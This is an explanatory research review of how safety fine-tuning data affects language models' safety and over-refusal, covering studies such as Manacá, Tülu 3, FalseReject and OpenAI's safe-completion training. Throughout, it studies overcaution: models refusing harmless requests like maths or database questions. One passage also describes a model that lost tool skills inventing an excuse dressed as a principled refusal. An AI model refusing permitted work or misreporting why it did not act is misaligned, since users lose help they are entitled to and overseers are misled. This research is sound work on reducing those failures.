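Ettinger and colleagues tested larger shares while choosing the data for Olmo 3. They started with 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 from one category at a time, so safety data could make up as much as half of the mix. In the tests for the Instruct model, adding safety data lowered the average score on eight general tests from 29.0 to 27.0, the largest drop for any category. Nearly all of that drop came from code, which fell from 23.2 to 14.0, and instruction following, which fell from 61.7 to 56.0. The drop in code may not be specific to safety data, because adding examples of precise instruction following lowered that score almost as much, to 14.6.

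For the Think model, which reasons before it answers, adding safety data instead raised the average score from 39.2 to 40.9. Most of the gain was on a test of conversational quality, where the score rose from 19.0 to 33.0. The starting mix came from a dataset of maths, code and science problems, so the safety examples probably helped by supplying ordinary conversation. The effect of safety data on other skills evidently depends on what the rest of the mix lacks.

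### Does more safety data always help?

At the other end of the scale, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrate RLHF*, added tens of thousands of safety examples to about 260,000 general ones and trained two open models with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the results for Qwen2-7B below, the hard safety test uses 10,000 difficult requests collected from a search app, and the ordinary one uses real requests to chatbots. The helpfulness score averages standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and code.

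| Safety data added | Approximate share | Safe answers, hard test | Safe answers, ordinary test | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 54.5% | 65.8% | 79.5% |
| 20,000 examples | 7% | 69.9% | 84.7% | 79.3% |
| 60,000 examples | 19% | 76.6% | 90.5% | 71.0% |
| 14,000 selected examples, modified DPO | 5% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 80.4% |

Going from 20,000 to 60,000 examples still made the model safer, but by less than the first 20,000 had, and it lowered the model's helpfulness score by more than eight points. Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern. Tan and colleagues call the resulting model "over safe" rather than "truly safe". They may be right, but their helpfulness score comes mostly from exam-style questions and doesn't directly measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

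The team chose the 14,000 examples in the last row by type, distinguishing prompts that contain harmful facts, prompts that express harmful intent, and prompts that do both. Recognising harmful intent is mostly a matter of behaviour, and performance on prompts that express it stopped improving after about 3,000 examples. Recognising harmful facts takes knowledge. A model that hasn't learned that acetaminophen is a common painkiller and acetomorphine is another name for heroin can't reliably treat them differently, however many refusals it was trained on. Scores on prompts with harmful facts kept rising slowly as the team added examples.

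A further test supports this explanation. Without any additional training data, a trained model went from answering 72.9% of prompts with harmful facts safely to answering 90.1% safely when the researchers let it look up information and check its own answer. The selected set therefore contained 10,000 examples with harmful facts, 3,000 with harmful intent and 1,000 with both.

The selection only partly explains the result in the last row. The team also changed the training method, using reward labels from human annotators to focus on the key parts of each answer, and reports that this change improved safety by itself. The study shows that 14,000 examples can be enough on these tests, but it doesn't show how well the same examples would work with ordinary DPO.

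A similar limit can appear when a customer later fine-tunes a finished model for a new task. In *GR-SAP* (2026), a safety ratio of 0.1 worked best, and harm usually increased again as the ratio rose towards 0.3. *DataRx* (2026) found that larger shares of safety data generally led to more over-refusal and sometimes to more harmful answers.

### Manacá's mix of refusals and general data

The developers of Manacá, the small Brazilian Portuguese model, discovered by accident the difference between the number of safety examples and their share of the training mix. They trained the model first on 291,223 general examples and then on a few thousand chosen for safety. The second set combined refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests, and general data.

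An early version of this second stage was about 49% general data. To improve safety, the team expanded its harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 and generated 1,539 refusals from them, but left the general data at 200 examples. The general data's share fell to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. Raising the general data to 1,700 examples restored its share to 48.7% and reduced over-refusal to 23.5%. The team then increased the helpful answers from 145 to 280, with extra weight on people seeking help in a crisis. Over-refusal fell to 11.8%, although the general data's share barely changed.

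Because these versions differed in several ways, the team then ran a more controlled scan, reported in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*. Every run used the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers, plus enough general data to make up 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% or 60% of the mix. The table shows five of the six runs, with the number of general examples calculated from these percentages.

| Share of general data | General examples | Harmful prompts refused (of 16) | Harmless prompts refused (of 34) |
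|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 200 | 16 | 11 |
| 30% | about 780 | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | about 1,210 | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | about 1,820 | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | about 2,730 | 15 | 4 |

The team recommends 40% safety data, based on a score that combines both kinds of error. That mix scores 92.5, against 92.1 at 30%, 90.7 at 50% and, by the same formula, 90.9 at 60%. These scores are too close to support a precise choice, since one more or one fewer refusal could change their order.

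The drop in over-refusal from 11 of 34 prompts to 2 is probably real, but the rise from 2 to 4 may well be chance. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 2% to 19% for 2 refusals and about 5% to 27% for 4. By the usual formula, distinguishing a rate of 6% from one of 12% takes about 350 prompts per model, or fewer if both models answer the same prompts. The team also trained only one model at each share of safety data, so random variation between training runs could explain some of the differences.

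Adding general data also increased the dataset from about 2,000 examples to about 4,500, so with the same number of passes through the data, the model at 60% trained for more than twice as many steps as the one at 10%. Some of the improvement could come from the extra training, although more training on the same refusals seems unlikely by itself to make a model refuse less.

The team had already chosen its final model, whose training mix was 48.3% general data. In larger tests, that model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. A mix in this range can evidently work well for Manacá, though the scan can't identify the best one.

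### Ordinary data protects ordinary behaviour

General data can prevent problems other than over-refusal. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic conversations that demonstrated good traits, either mixed with the ordinary SFT data or alone after ordinary fine-tuning. Training on the synthetic conversations alone was much more likely to make the model behave strangely.

The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety in the synthetic prompts. They had written every prompt to give the model a chance to show one of the traits, so many kinds of everyday request never appeared. Without examples of those requests to counter it, a habit such as asking for clarification could spread to them.

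Models can also lose skills. The synthetic conversations contained no tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to run a search or a program, and some of the trained models became worse at using tools. This can distort safety tests. One of DeepMind's tests pressures a model to break a rule while it carries out a task with tools. A model that can no longer use tools can't break the rule, and it may invent an excuse for not acting that looks like a principled refusal. Developers can catch this by testing tool use on harmless tasks alongside the safety tests.

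DeepMind tried different fractions of synthetic data and found little change in its general tests of conversation and coding. It doesn't recommend a particular fraction, but it does advise mixing the synthetic data with the data the model would otherwise have trained on.

### Why a good share in one recipe may fail in another

The share of safety data in a training mix depends on which training stages are counted. Manacá's 1,539 refusals made up 44% of the final model's second stage, but only 0.5% of all its fine-tuning examples. Neither figure would be a sensible target for a developer who trains on everything in one stage, as the Tülu 3 team did. When a model is trained on its refusals last, in a concentrated block, no later general training weakens their effect.

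Preference training may need a different share again. Safety prompts made up about 15% of the pool from which Tülu 3 drew its preference data, a larger share than in its SFT data. The 8-billion-parameter model's safety score still fell from 93.1 to 87.2 during preference training.

The kind of model and the source of its answers matter too. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct scored 89.5 on the team's safety tests and Olmo 3 Think scored 65.8. Safety data made up 5.1% of Instruct's mix and 4.0% of Think's, and came from the same three collections. Such a small difference in share is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 24 points. Think's safety examples included reasoning written by DeepSeek R1, while Instruct's had no written-out reasoning. Instruct also started from a model that had already been through Think's SFT stage, so it trained on safety data twice.

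Finally, the overall share can hide the proportions that matter most. Suppose that a model can't tell apart the prompts in some group, such as all those containing a violent verb, and that the training data has a refusals and b full answers for that group. The model minimises its loss by refusing these prompts with probability:

a ÷ (a + b)

With 90 refusals and 10 full answers to prompts containing a violent verb, the model refuses such prompts 90% of the time. Adding 10,000 general examples without a violent verb makes safety data a much smaller share of the mix but leaves the refusal rate at 90%. Adding 90 harmless questions with a violent verb, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, lowers it to 47%. Real models make finer distinctions, and what they learn from one group of prompts carries over to others, which is probably why ordinary data helped Manacá. But a few harmless examples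 that resemble the harmful ones can do more to prevent over-refusal than a large change in the mix.

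## Which harmless examples prevent over-refusal?

Harmless examples prevent over-refusal best when they share the wording, topic or framing that a model would otherwise learn to refuse. In one experiment, 248 closely matched examples worked better than about 22,000 general ones. Even well-chosen examples rarely return the refusal rate on harmless requests to its level before safety training, and they usually cause the model to give a few more harmful answers.

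### How a model learns to refuse surface cues

Most of the wording in a harmful request is harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help making a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers. Only the deception is harmful. The polite opening, the video and the product endorsement also occur in innocent requests, but if every training example that contains them ends in a refusal, the model can learn to refuse the innocent requests too. The paper calls these cues refusal triggers.

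Researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts, changing only what was needed to make them harmless. For example, a request about stealing documents from an office cabinet became a question about accessing the cabinet legally. The researchers then trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refused requests, on refusals alone. Its refusal rate on the rewritten prompts rose from 3.6% to 100%. It still refused 96.4% of looser rewrites that kept little more than the general subject. Giving harmless data 80% of the weight in the training loss lowered these two rates to 71.4% and 45.4%, respectively.

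*Discern Truth from Falsehood* explains the spread in terms of gradients, which specify how each of a model's weights would have to change to alter its output. If a model trains on a refusal of prompt x, the effect on another prompt x′ is roughly:

change in the log-probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how much the gradients for the two prompts overlap. The researchers trained three models on 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 refusals. The overlap between harmful and harmless-looking prompts stayed high throughout training, so refusals of both rose together. Partway through, even an ordinary question about how hurricanes form had roughly a 10% chance of being refused.

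Adding borderline prompts to the training mix gave uneven results. The prompts came from XSTest, a hand-written test with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On the hardest prompts in OR-Bench, the share that Qwen2.5-7B answered rose from 34% to 53%. For Llama 3 8B it stayed at 59%, and for Qwen2.5-1.5B it fell from 72% to 69%.

The researchers then used the same XSTest prompts in a separate stage before safety training, which pushed apart the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless-looking prompts. The three shares rose to 71%, 85% and 83%, with little or no loss of safety. However, a model judge preferred the two larger models' general answers to those of the ordinarily trained versions only about 46% of the time. The effect of a harmless example evidently depends on both its content and how it is used in training.

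### Mining a model's own failures

The harmful half of the data also affects which cues a model learns. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, chose harmful prompts by how often the model they were about to train failed on them. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt, and three safety classifiers voted on each answer:

harmful rate = answers that at least two classifiers label harmful ÷ 64

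A prompt is eligible if its harmful rate is above 0 and below 1, so that the model has at least one failure to learn from and at least one safe answer to imitate. The team tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 5,000 adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. The model never failed on 2,607 of them and always failed on 5, which left 2,388 eligible. Most of these were fairly easy for the model. It gave at most three harmful answers out of 64 on 31% of them, and it failed at least 80% of the time on fewer than 5%.

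The training answer to each eligible prompt was one of the model's own safe answers, picked at random. For the harmless side, the researchers took adversarially framed harmless prompts, sampled four answers to each, and kept a prompt if at least one answer was not a refusal. They then built five training sets:

| Training set | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | The 1,194 with the highest harmful rates | None |
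| Random | 1,194 drawn at random from the pool | None |
| Control | None | 1,194 plainly worded |
| Hard-Mixed | Same as Hard | 1,194 adversarially framed |
| Random-Mixed | Same as Random | 1,194 adversarially framed |

These counts are from the halfway point of each run, when the team measured results. By then, the Hard run had used every prompt with a harmful rate above about 9.4% (6 of 64 answers), and the remaining prompts were too easy to teach the model much. The team chose this cutoff after looking at the harmful rates. Each prompt had the same training answer in every set that included it, so Hard and Random differ only in their prompts.

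The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

| Training set | ASR, adversarial harmful prompts | Refusals, adversarially framed harmless prompts | Refusals, plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

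Training on the hardest prompts alone nearly eliminated harmful answers, but also made the model refuse most harmless requests with similar framing. The Control set had a much smaller effect, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the change. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts reversed more than half of the rise in over-refusal but lost about a third of the safety gain. It also more than halved refusals of plain harmless prompts, although the mix contained none of these. The same pattern appeared in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where training on the hardest prompts alone raised refusals of adversarially framed harmless prompts from 14.3% to 90.0%, and mixing lowered them only to 66.2%.

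Filtering may have removed the most instructive prompts, as in Lee and colleagues' test of unguided answers. The filter dropped about 9% of the harmless prompts because the 8-billion-parameter model refused each of them in all four attempts.

The study doesn't show how much the adversarial framing of the harmless prompts mattered, because none of the sets combined harmful prompts with plain harmless ones. The mixed sets were also twice as large as the others.

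### Hard prompts or random ones?

Choosing the hardest harmful prompts instead of a random selection made little difference when the training set had no harmless prompts. In the mixed sets, the hardest prompts led to fewer harmful answers than a random selection (5.1% against 7.9%) but many more refusals of adversarially framed harmless requests (49.0% against 30.0%). The smaller model showed the same trade-off, with 3.4% against 6.8% for harmful answers and 66.2% against 52.4% for refusals.

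Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on only the hardest prompts teaches a model to refuse anything that looks like an attack, while a broader selection teaches finer distinctions. After Random-Mixed training, the 8-billion-parameter model refused about as many adversarially framed harmless prompts as after a Control run of the same length (30.5%). But on a second test of such prompts, it refused 39.8%, compared with 24.2% after the Control run. On plain harmless prompts, Hard-Mixed training led to fewer refusals in the larger model, and Random-Mixed training led to fewer in the smaller one.

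### What the rates would mean for a million requests

Harmful requests are probably a small minority of what an assistant receives, so a modest rise in over-refusal can affect far more people than a large fall in ASR. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. The table applies the ASR to those 1,000 and the refusal rate for plain harmless prompts to the other 999,000.

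| Training set | Harmful answers | Harmful answers prevented | Harmless requests refused | Refusals added | Refusals added per harmful answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 115 | – | 44,955 | – | – |
| Hard | 21 | 94 | 319,680 | 274,725 | about 2,900 |
| Random | 31 | 84 | 356,643 | 311,688 | about 3,700 |
| Hard-Mixed | 51 | 64 | 142,857 | 97,902 | about 1,500 |
| Random-Mixed | 79 | 36 | 166,833 | 121,878 | about 3,400 |

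Compared with Hard, Hard-Mixed lets through 30 more harmful answers and avoids about 177,000 refusals. If q is the share of requests that are harmful, the last column is:

((1 − q) ÷ q) × (rise in refusal rate ÷ fall in ASR)

With q at 0.1%, the first factor is 999. If 1% of requests were harmful, that factor would be 99, and Hard-Mixed would add about 150 refusals for each harmful answer it prevented. Adversarially framed harmless requests hardly affect the totals. Even if they made up 1% of the harmless traffic, plain requests would account for at least 95% of the refusals in every row.

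Totals in real use would be quite different, because the test prompts are not a sample of what people ask. The harmless prompts come from the WildGuardMix safety collection, while many real requests are for things like recipes, emails and code. If only one harmless request in 100 resembled the test prompts and the model answered all the others, Hard-Mixed would add about 980 refusals, or roughly 15 per harmful answer prevented.

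The ASR is equally specific to its test. The 11.5% figure comes entirely from harmful prompts with adversarial framing. On ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, the untrained model's ASR was only 1.1%, and Hard-Mixed lowered it to 0.1%. For 1,000 requests of that kind, training would prevent about ten harmful answers instead of 64. However, the tests scored one answer per prompt, and a determined attacker can rephrase and try again. The counts also give every harmful answer the same weight, and every refusal the same weight. Developers need to measure refusals on a sample of their own traffic to learn how much over-refusal the training would cause in practice.

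### Harmless data matched to the triggers

Xue and colleagues turned their rewritten prompts into training data. They paired 248 of them with helpful answers and compared the result with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The harmful examples were the same in both cases. For the uncensored Llama 3 model, the results after supervised fine-tuning were:

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
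|---|---|---|---|
| General chat prompts refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful prompts answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Database questions contain words such as "drop", "inject" and "execute", which sound dangerous in other contexts. With matched examples, the model mostly stopped refusing these questions. The paper says refusal rates with matched data were lower than before training, but in its own figures they were higher on every test in this table.

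The results with Alpaca are surprisingly bad, although in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Qwen2.5-7B trained on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals still answered at least 80% of the prompts in three of five over-refusal tests. A model that refuses nearly all school maths was probably affected by its training settings as well as its harmless data, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of matching.

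Xue and colleagues provide better evidence in another experiment, where they trained on looser rewrites that shared less with the harmful prompts. The model refused 21.1% of general chat prompts after training on the closest rewrites, and 54.6% and then 60.3% as the rewrites got looser. The share of harmful prompts it answered fell from 8.0% to around 4%. Closer matches therefore reduce over-refusal more, but they also make the model somewhat less safe.

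The increase in harmful prompts answered was larger in reinforcement learning. With matched data, the model refused 57.1% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, compared with 98.5% with Alpaca, but it also answered 25.3% of harmful prompts, up from 8.2%. All these figures come from searching responses for stock refusal phrases, which can miss refusals worded differently.

### Pairs on either side of a boundary

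A developer can also write the harmless examples together with the harmful ones. López-Ávila and colleagues did this to separate requests for political propaganda from factual questions. They first trained Qwen3-8B on refusals alone. Its refusal rate on harmful political requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and its average rate of unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 2%, so much of the apparent gain in general safety may be indiscriminate refusal.

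To help distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, the team had a model turn each harmful prompt into two prompts on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. In one pair about Australia's refugee policy, the harmless prompt asks what role the border force played, and the harmful one asks for a one-sided attack on it. Because the prompts also share many words, the model being trained has to tell them apart by what the user wants done.

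The researchers added 4,986 harmless prompts from such pairs to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. Refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2% on the harmless prompts (443 fewer) and from 91.9% to 87.7% on the harmful ones (64 fewer). Training kept the model's predictions on the added prompts close to those of the original model, rather than teaching it to imitate stored answers as fine-tuning typically does. This may have contributed to the result.

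The benefit was mostly limited to prompts near the boundary that the pairs described. In a later comparison, adding a checked version of the harmless prompts cut refusals on the harmless side by 48 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 53 for a DeepSeek model, but barely changed XSTest refusals. The team's collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous reduced those refusals more. A developer may need several kinds of harmless examples because they correct different mistakes.

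XSTest refusals fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when the team replaced another model's harmless answers with Qwen3-8B's own verified answers to nearly the same prompts, though unsafe answers rose modestly. Changing the random seed in some runs shifted XSTest refusals by up to 8 points and refusals on the harmless side of the pairs by up to 6.5, so the large effects are probably real and the small ones uncertain. All the training pairs were about politics.

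### Is there a best ratio of harmless to harmful examples?

Gupta and colleagues tested only one ratio, with one harmless prompt for each harmful one. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested others in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*. They put 250 harmful requests and 500 general instructions inside the same seven kinds of disguise, so that a model could not use the disguise alone to decide whether to refuse. The training answers first restate the plain request and then respond to it. Adding two undisguised versions of each harmful request brought the data to 2,250 harmful and 3,500 harmless examples.

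The team then varied the number of harmless examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B on each mix. The third column below averages refusals over five reworded versions of a harmful-request test, where higher is better. The last column gives refusals of hard OR-Bench prompts, where lower is better.

| Harmless examples per harmful one | Harmless examples | Reworded harmful prompts refused | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused |
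|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| 0.25 | 562 | 40.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.50 | 1,125 | 47.1% | 49.1% |
| 1.00 | 2,250 | 48.3% | 64.1% |
| 1.50 | 3,375 | 60.3% | 67.1% |
| 1.56 | 3,500 | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 2.00 | 4,500 | 48.0% | 58.2% |

Neither measure moves steadily with the ratio. Over-refusal is lowest at 0.50, rises as the team adds more harmless examples, and falls again at 2.00. The table appears to reflect one training run per ratio, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The safety results also depend on the judge. A second judge put the untrained model's refusals of reworded harmful prompts at 48.2% instead of 22.1%, largely because the two disagreed about prompts written in a simple cipher. The judges nearly agreed on over-refusal, at 25.7% and 23.2%.

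At every ratio, the model refused far more harmless prompts after training than before. In a separate test, adding harmless examples seemed to increase over-refusal. The rate was 65.6% after training on the harmful examples alone, 72.7% with 2,000 plain instructions added, and 76.0% with 3,500 disguised ones added instead.

This result probably differs from those of studies in which harmless examples helped because the examples were different. Wu and colleagues put disguises around general instructions, such as a question about reducing air pollution, whereas OR-Bench prompts have sensitive topics and usually no disguise. The harmless examples in Wu's training data shared the harmful ones' framing but not their subjects, so they probably did little to help the model tell a sensitive topic from a harmful request. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, used the same kind of framing in the harmless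 prompts they trained and tested on.

The team got a better result from the same examples by changing the training loss. For each version x of a request, it computed a refusal score at the start of the response:

s(x) = score of the likeliest refusal opening − score of the likeliest answering opening

The new loss penalises differences in s between three disguised versions of the same request. It also pushes the average s above 5 for harmful requests and below −5 for harmless ones. After training with this loss, Qwen2.5-7B refused 17.4% of the OR-Bench prompts, fewer than before training, and still refused 46.7% of the reworded harmful prompts. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B over-refused less with this loss than with the team's other main method, but more than before training.

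### Selecting prompts that models refuse

General instructions may not contain the cues that trigger needless refusals, so some developers search for harmless prompts that models refuse. Zhang and colleagues did this to build FalseReject, a set of 16,000 prompts. Human annotators checked the 1,100 prompts in its test set. Among 29 models available in early 2025, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with fewer than half of those test prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5%. The researchers report that fine-tuning on the other 15,000 prompts substantially reduced needless refusals without weakening safety or general ability.

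Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, adapted this approach to build a set of only 2,400 examples, half harmful and half harmless. They chose prompts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme such as financial fraud. A feature's safety score compares how often it is active in safety data and in general data:

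score = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) − ln(g ÷ (1 − g))

Here p is the share of safety prompts that activate the feature, and g is the share of general prompts that do. A feature counts as safety-related if its score is above zero, and one active in 10% of safety prompts and 1% of general ones scores about 2.4. The algorithm repeatedly picks the prompt that adds the most new safety features per word. Without dividing by length, long prompts would dominate the selection because they activate more features.

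The harmful half consists of 1,200 prompts from an existing dataset, TRIDENT-Edge. The harmless half began as 1,200 OR-Bench prompts, which a model rewrote until a safety classifier flagged them but a stronger model still judged them harmless. A professional safety reviewer approved 91% of a sample of 200.

The researchers trained a Llama 3.1 8B model that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training. The table averages six measures of unsafe answers and five of over-refusal.

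| Training data | Examples | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless halves together | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Harmful prompts only | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless prompts only | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| WildJailbreak, random sample | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |

TRIDENT-Edge has no harmless prompts, so high over-refusal after training on it is unsurprising. The comparison with WildJailbreak is fairer, because both it and the small set contain harmful and harmless prompts. Training on the small set led to fewer unsafe answers than training on WildJailbreak, with about the same over-refusal. On Qwen3.5-9B, the two datasets led to about the same number of unsafe answers, but the small set led to less over-refusal (15.9% versus 28.5%).

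The results behind these averages differ widely between tests. After training on WildJailbreak, Qwen3.5-9B refused only 6.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts but 56.3% of FalseReject's. After training on the small set, it refused 18.8% of XSTest's and 8.9% of FalseReject's. The small set's harmless prompts came from a process modelled on FalseReject's, so it may have done better on that test partly because its prompts resembled the test's. Over-refusal tests evidently measure different kinds of over-refusal, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

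It is also unclear how much the feature-based selection contributed to the lower over-refusal. The choice of features can matter. When Li and colleagues instead selected prompts using features that a language model had labelled as safety-related, over-refusal rose from 27.7% to 39.1% on the Llama model and from 15.9% to 18.8% on Qwen3.5-9B. But they did not rewrite a random selection of harmless prompts in the same way, which would have separated the effect of the selection from that of the rewriting. This test would take little compute, since training the Llama model on the 2,400 examples took about one GPU-hour.

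## Can training go beyond a choice between answering and refusing?

In most of the training data described so far, the right response to each prompt is either an answer or a refusal. This doesn't suit questions where a general answer is harmless but a detailed one could help someone cause harm. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completion training, which rewards a model for being as helpful as its safety policy allows. In OpenAI's tests, models trained this way gave fewer unsafe answers to ambiguous questions, and the unsafe answers they did give were less severe. However, the method depends on a grader that can detect when an answer is dangerously detailed.

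### Why dual-use questions don't fit two labels

A dual-use question has both legitimate and harmful uses. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3 two versions of a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI had trained o3, a reasoning model, either to comply or to refuse. It gave full specifications when the wording resembled an engineering exercise, but refused outright when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious. Both versions asked for the same information, so at least one response was wrong.

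Relabelling the prompts would not solve the problem, because a model learns to supply details that someone could misuse if developers label dual-use questions safe, and to turn away students and professionals if they label them unsafe. Borderline prompts with full answers can teach a model that some questions are less dangerous than they sound, but a detailed enough answer to a dual-use question may be as dangerous as the question suggests.

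OpenAI therefore changed its written policy on illicit behaviour. The test used to be whether a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, for example through step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting or sensitive data. If a user asks how thieves steal cars, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods, which could help owners protect their cars, but it may not give instructions. Intent still matters, so the model should refuse even a general overview if the user states a clear wish to cause harm.

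### Three kinds of training answer

The supervised examples come from a process much like deliberative alignment, in which a model writes its answers with the relevant policy temporarily in the prompt. The main change is in the instruction that comes with the policy. The model used to choose between complying and refusing, and now it chooses among three responses:

- **Direct answer:** a full answer to a harmless question.
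- **Safe completion:** general guidance without operational detail, for content that the policy restricts but does not forbid.
- **Refusal with redirection:** a polite refusal with a short reason and a constructive alternative.

In one published example of the third kind, a user asks about getting away with shoplifting. In its chain of thought, the assistant identifies this as a request for help with theft and plans a response. It then declines, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the item.

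### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

In reinforcement learning (RL), two reward models score each response from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s). The final reward is their product:

r = h × s

A response that fully complies with the policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a minor violation gets a score in between. The helpfulness score is high if the response does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

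Invented scores for the question about car theft show which answers this reward favours. The last column shows the result if the reward were the average of the two scores instead.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| General overview, with advice for owners | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Refusal, with advice for owners | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
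| Refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Averaging the scores would give the detailed instructions almost as much reward as the bare refusal. Multiplying them gives the instructions no reward and the bare refusal very little. NVIDIA's preference pairs penalise refusals of safe prompts, whereas this reward discourages curt refusals of harmful ones too.

The formula doesn't rule out every violation. Suppose a response has a helpfulness score of 0.5 and a safety score of 1, and that extra detail would change these to 0.6 and 0.9. The reward rises from 0.50 to 0.54, so training favours the slightly unsafe version. Extra detail raises the reward whenever it increases the helpfulness score by a larger factor than it reduces the safety score. To prevent this, the safety score has to drop sharply as soon as an answer contains a violation.

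### GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, with o3. The two models also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the team also trained two versions of a model similar to the smaller o4-mini, changing only the type of safety training.

The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model judged whether each answer was safe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. The table compares the results of safe-completion training and refusal training.

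| User's apparent intent | Safety, controlled experiment | Helpfulness, controlled experiment | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking vs o3 | Helpfulness, GPT-5 Thinking vs o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher | Much higher |

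The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is partly due to the scoring scale. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice can score 2, so adding advice to refusals can raise the average by one point even if the model doesn't fulfill any part of a request.

In the controlled experiment, safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the additional errors were probably mild, as one would expect from a reward that tolerates small violations.

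In both comparisons, safe-completion training made unsafe answers less harmful overall for all three kinds of intent. A separate grader, which did not see OpenAI's policy, rated the harmfulness of these answers as negligible, low, moderate or high. On malicious prompts, the clearest change was a fall in the share rated high. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

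Such shares can mislead, because extra mild errors lower the share of severe ones without reducing their number. The team also calculated the ratings as shares of all answers, safe and unsafe, and found the same shift.

Human reviewers reached similar conclusions when they compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers assessed each pair, using their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy.

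| Reviewers' judgement | Controlled, refusal training | Controlled, safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answer is the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5's greater ability can't explain the whole improvement, because such answers also fell by a third in the controlled experiment.

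### What OpenAI's 2026 models show

OpenAI still used safe completions in late 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the "safe completion rate" as its main measure of how models handle difficult prompts. OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter limit in high-risk situations, where it gives safe completions to a wider range of dual-use biology questions. In describing this training, OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward is still the product of two scores.

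The biology training data includes real prompts, synthetic ones, and "semi-synthetic" ones that start from scenarios of how an attacker might proceed. The table shows scores for the resulting behaviour, taken from the Astra card and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Higher scores are better, and all were measured without the model's external filters.

| Model | Severe-risk biology prompts, safe response | Dual-use biology prompts, safe response | Harmless biology prompts, not over-refused |
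|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
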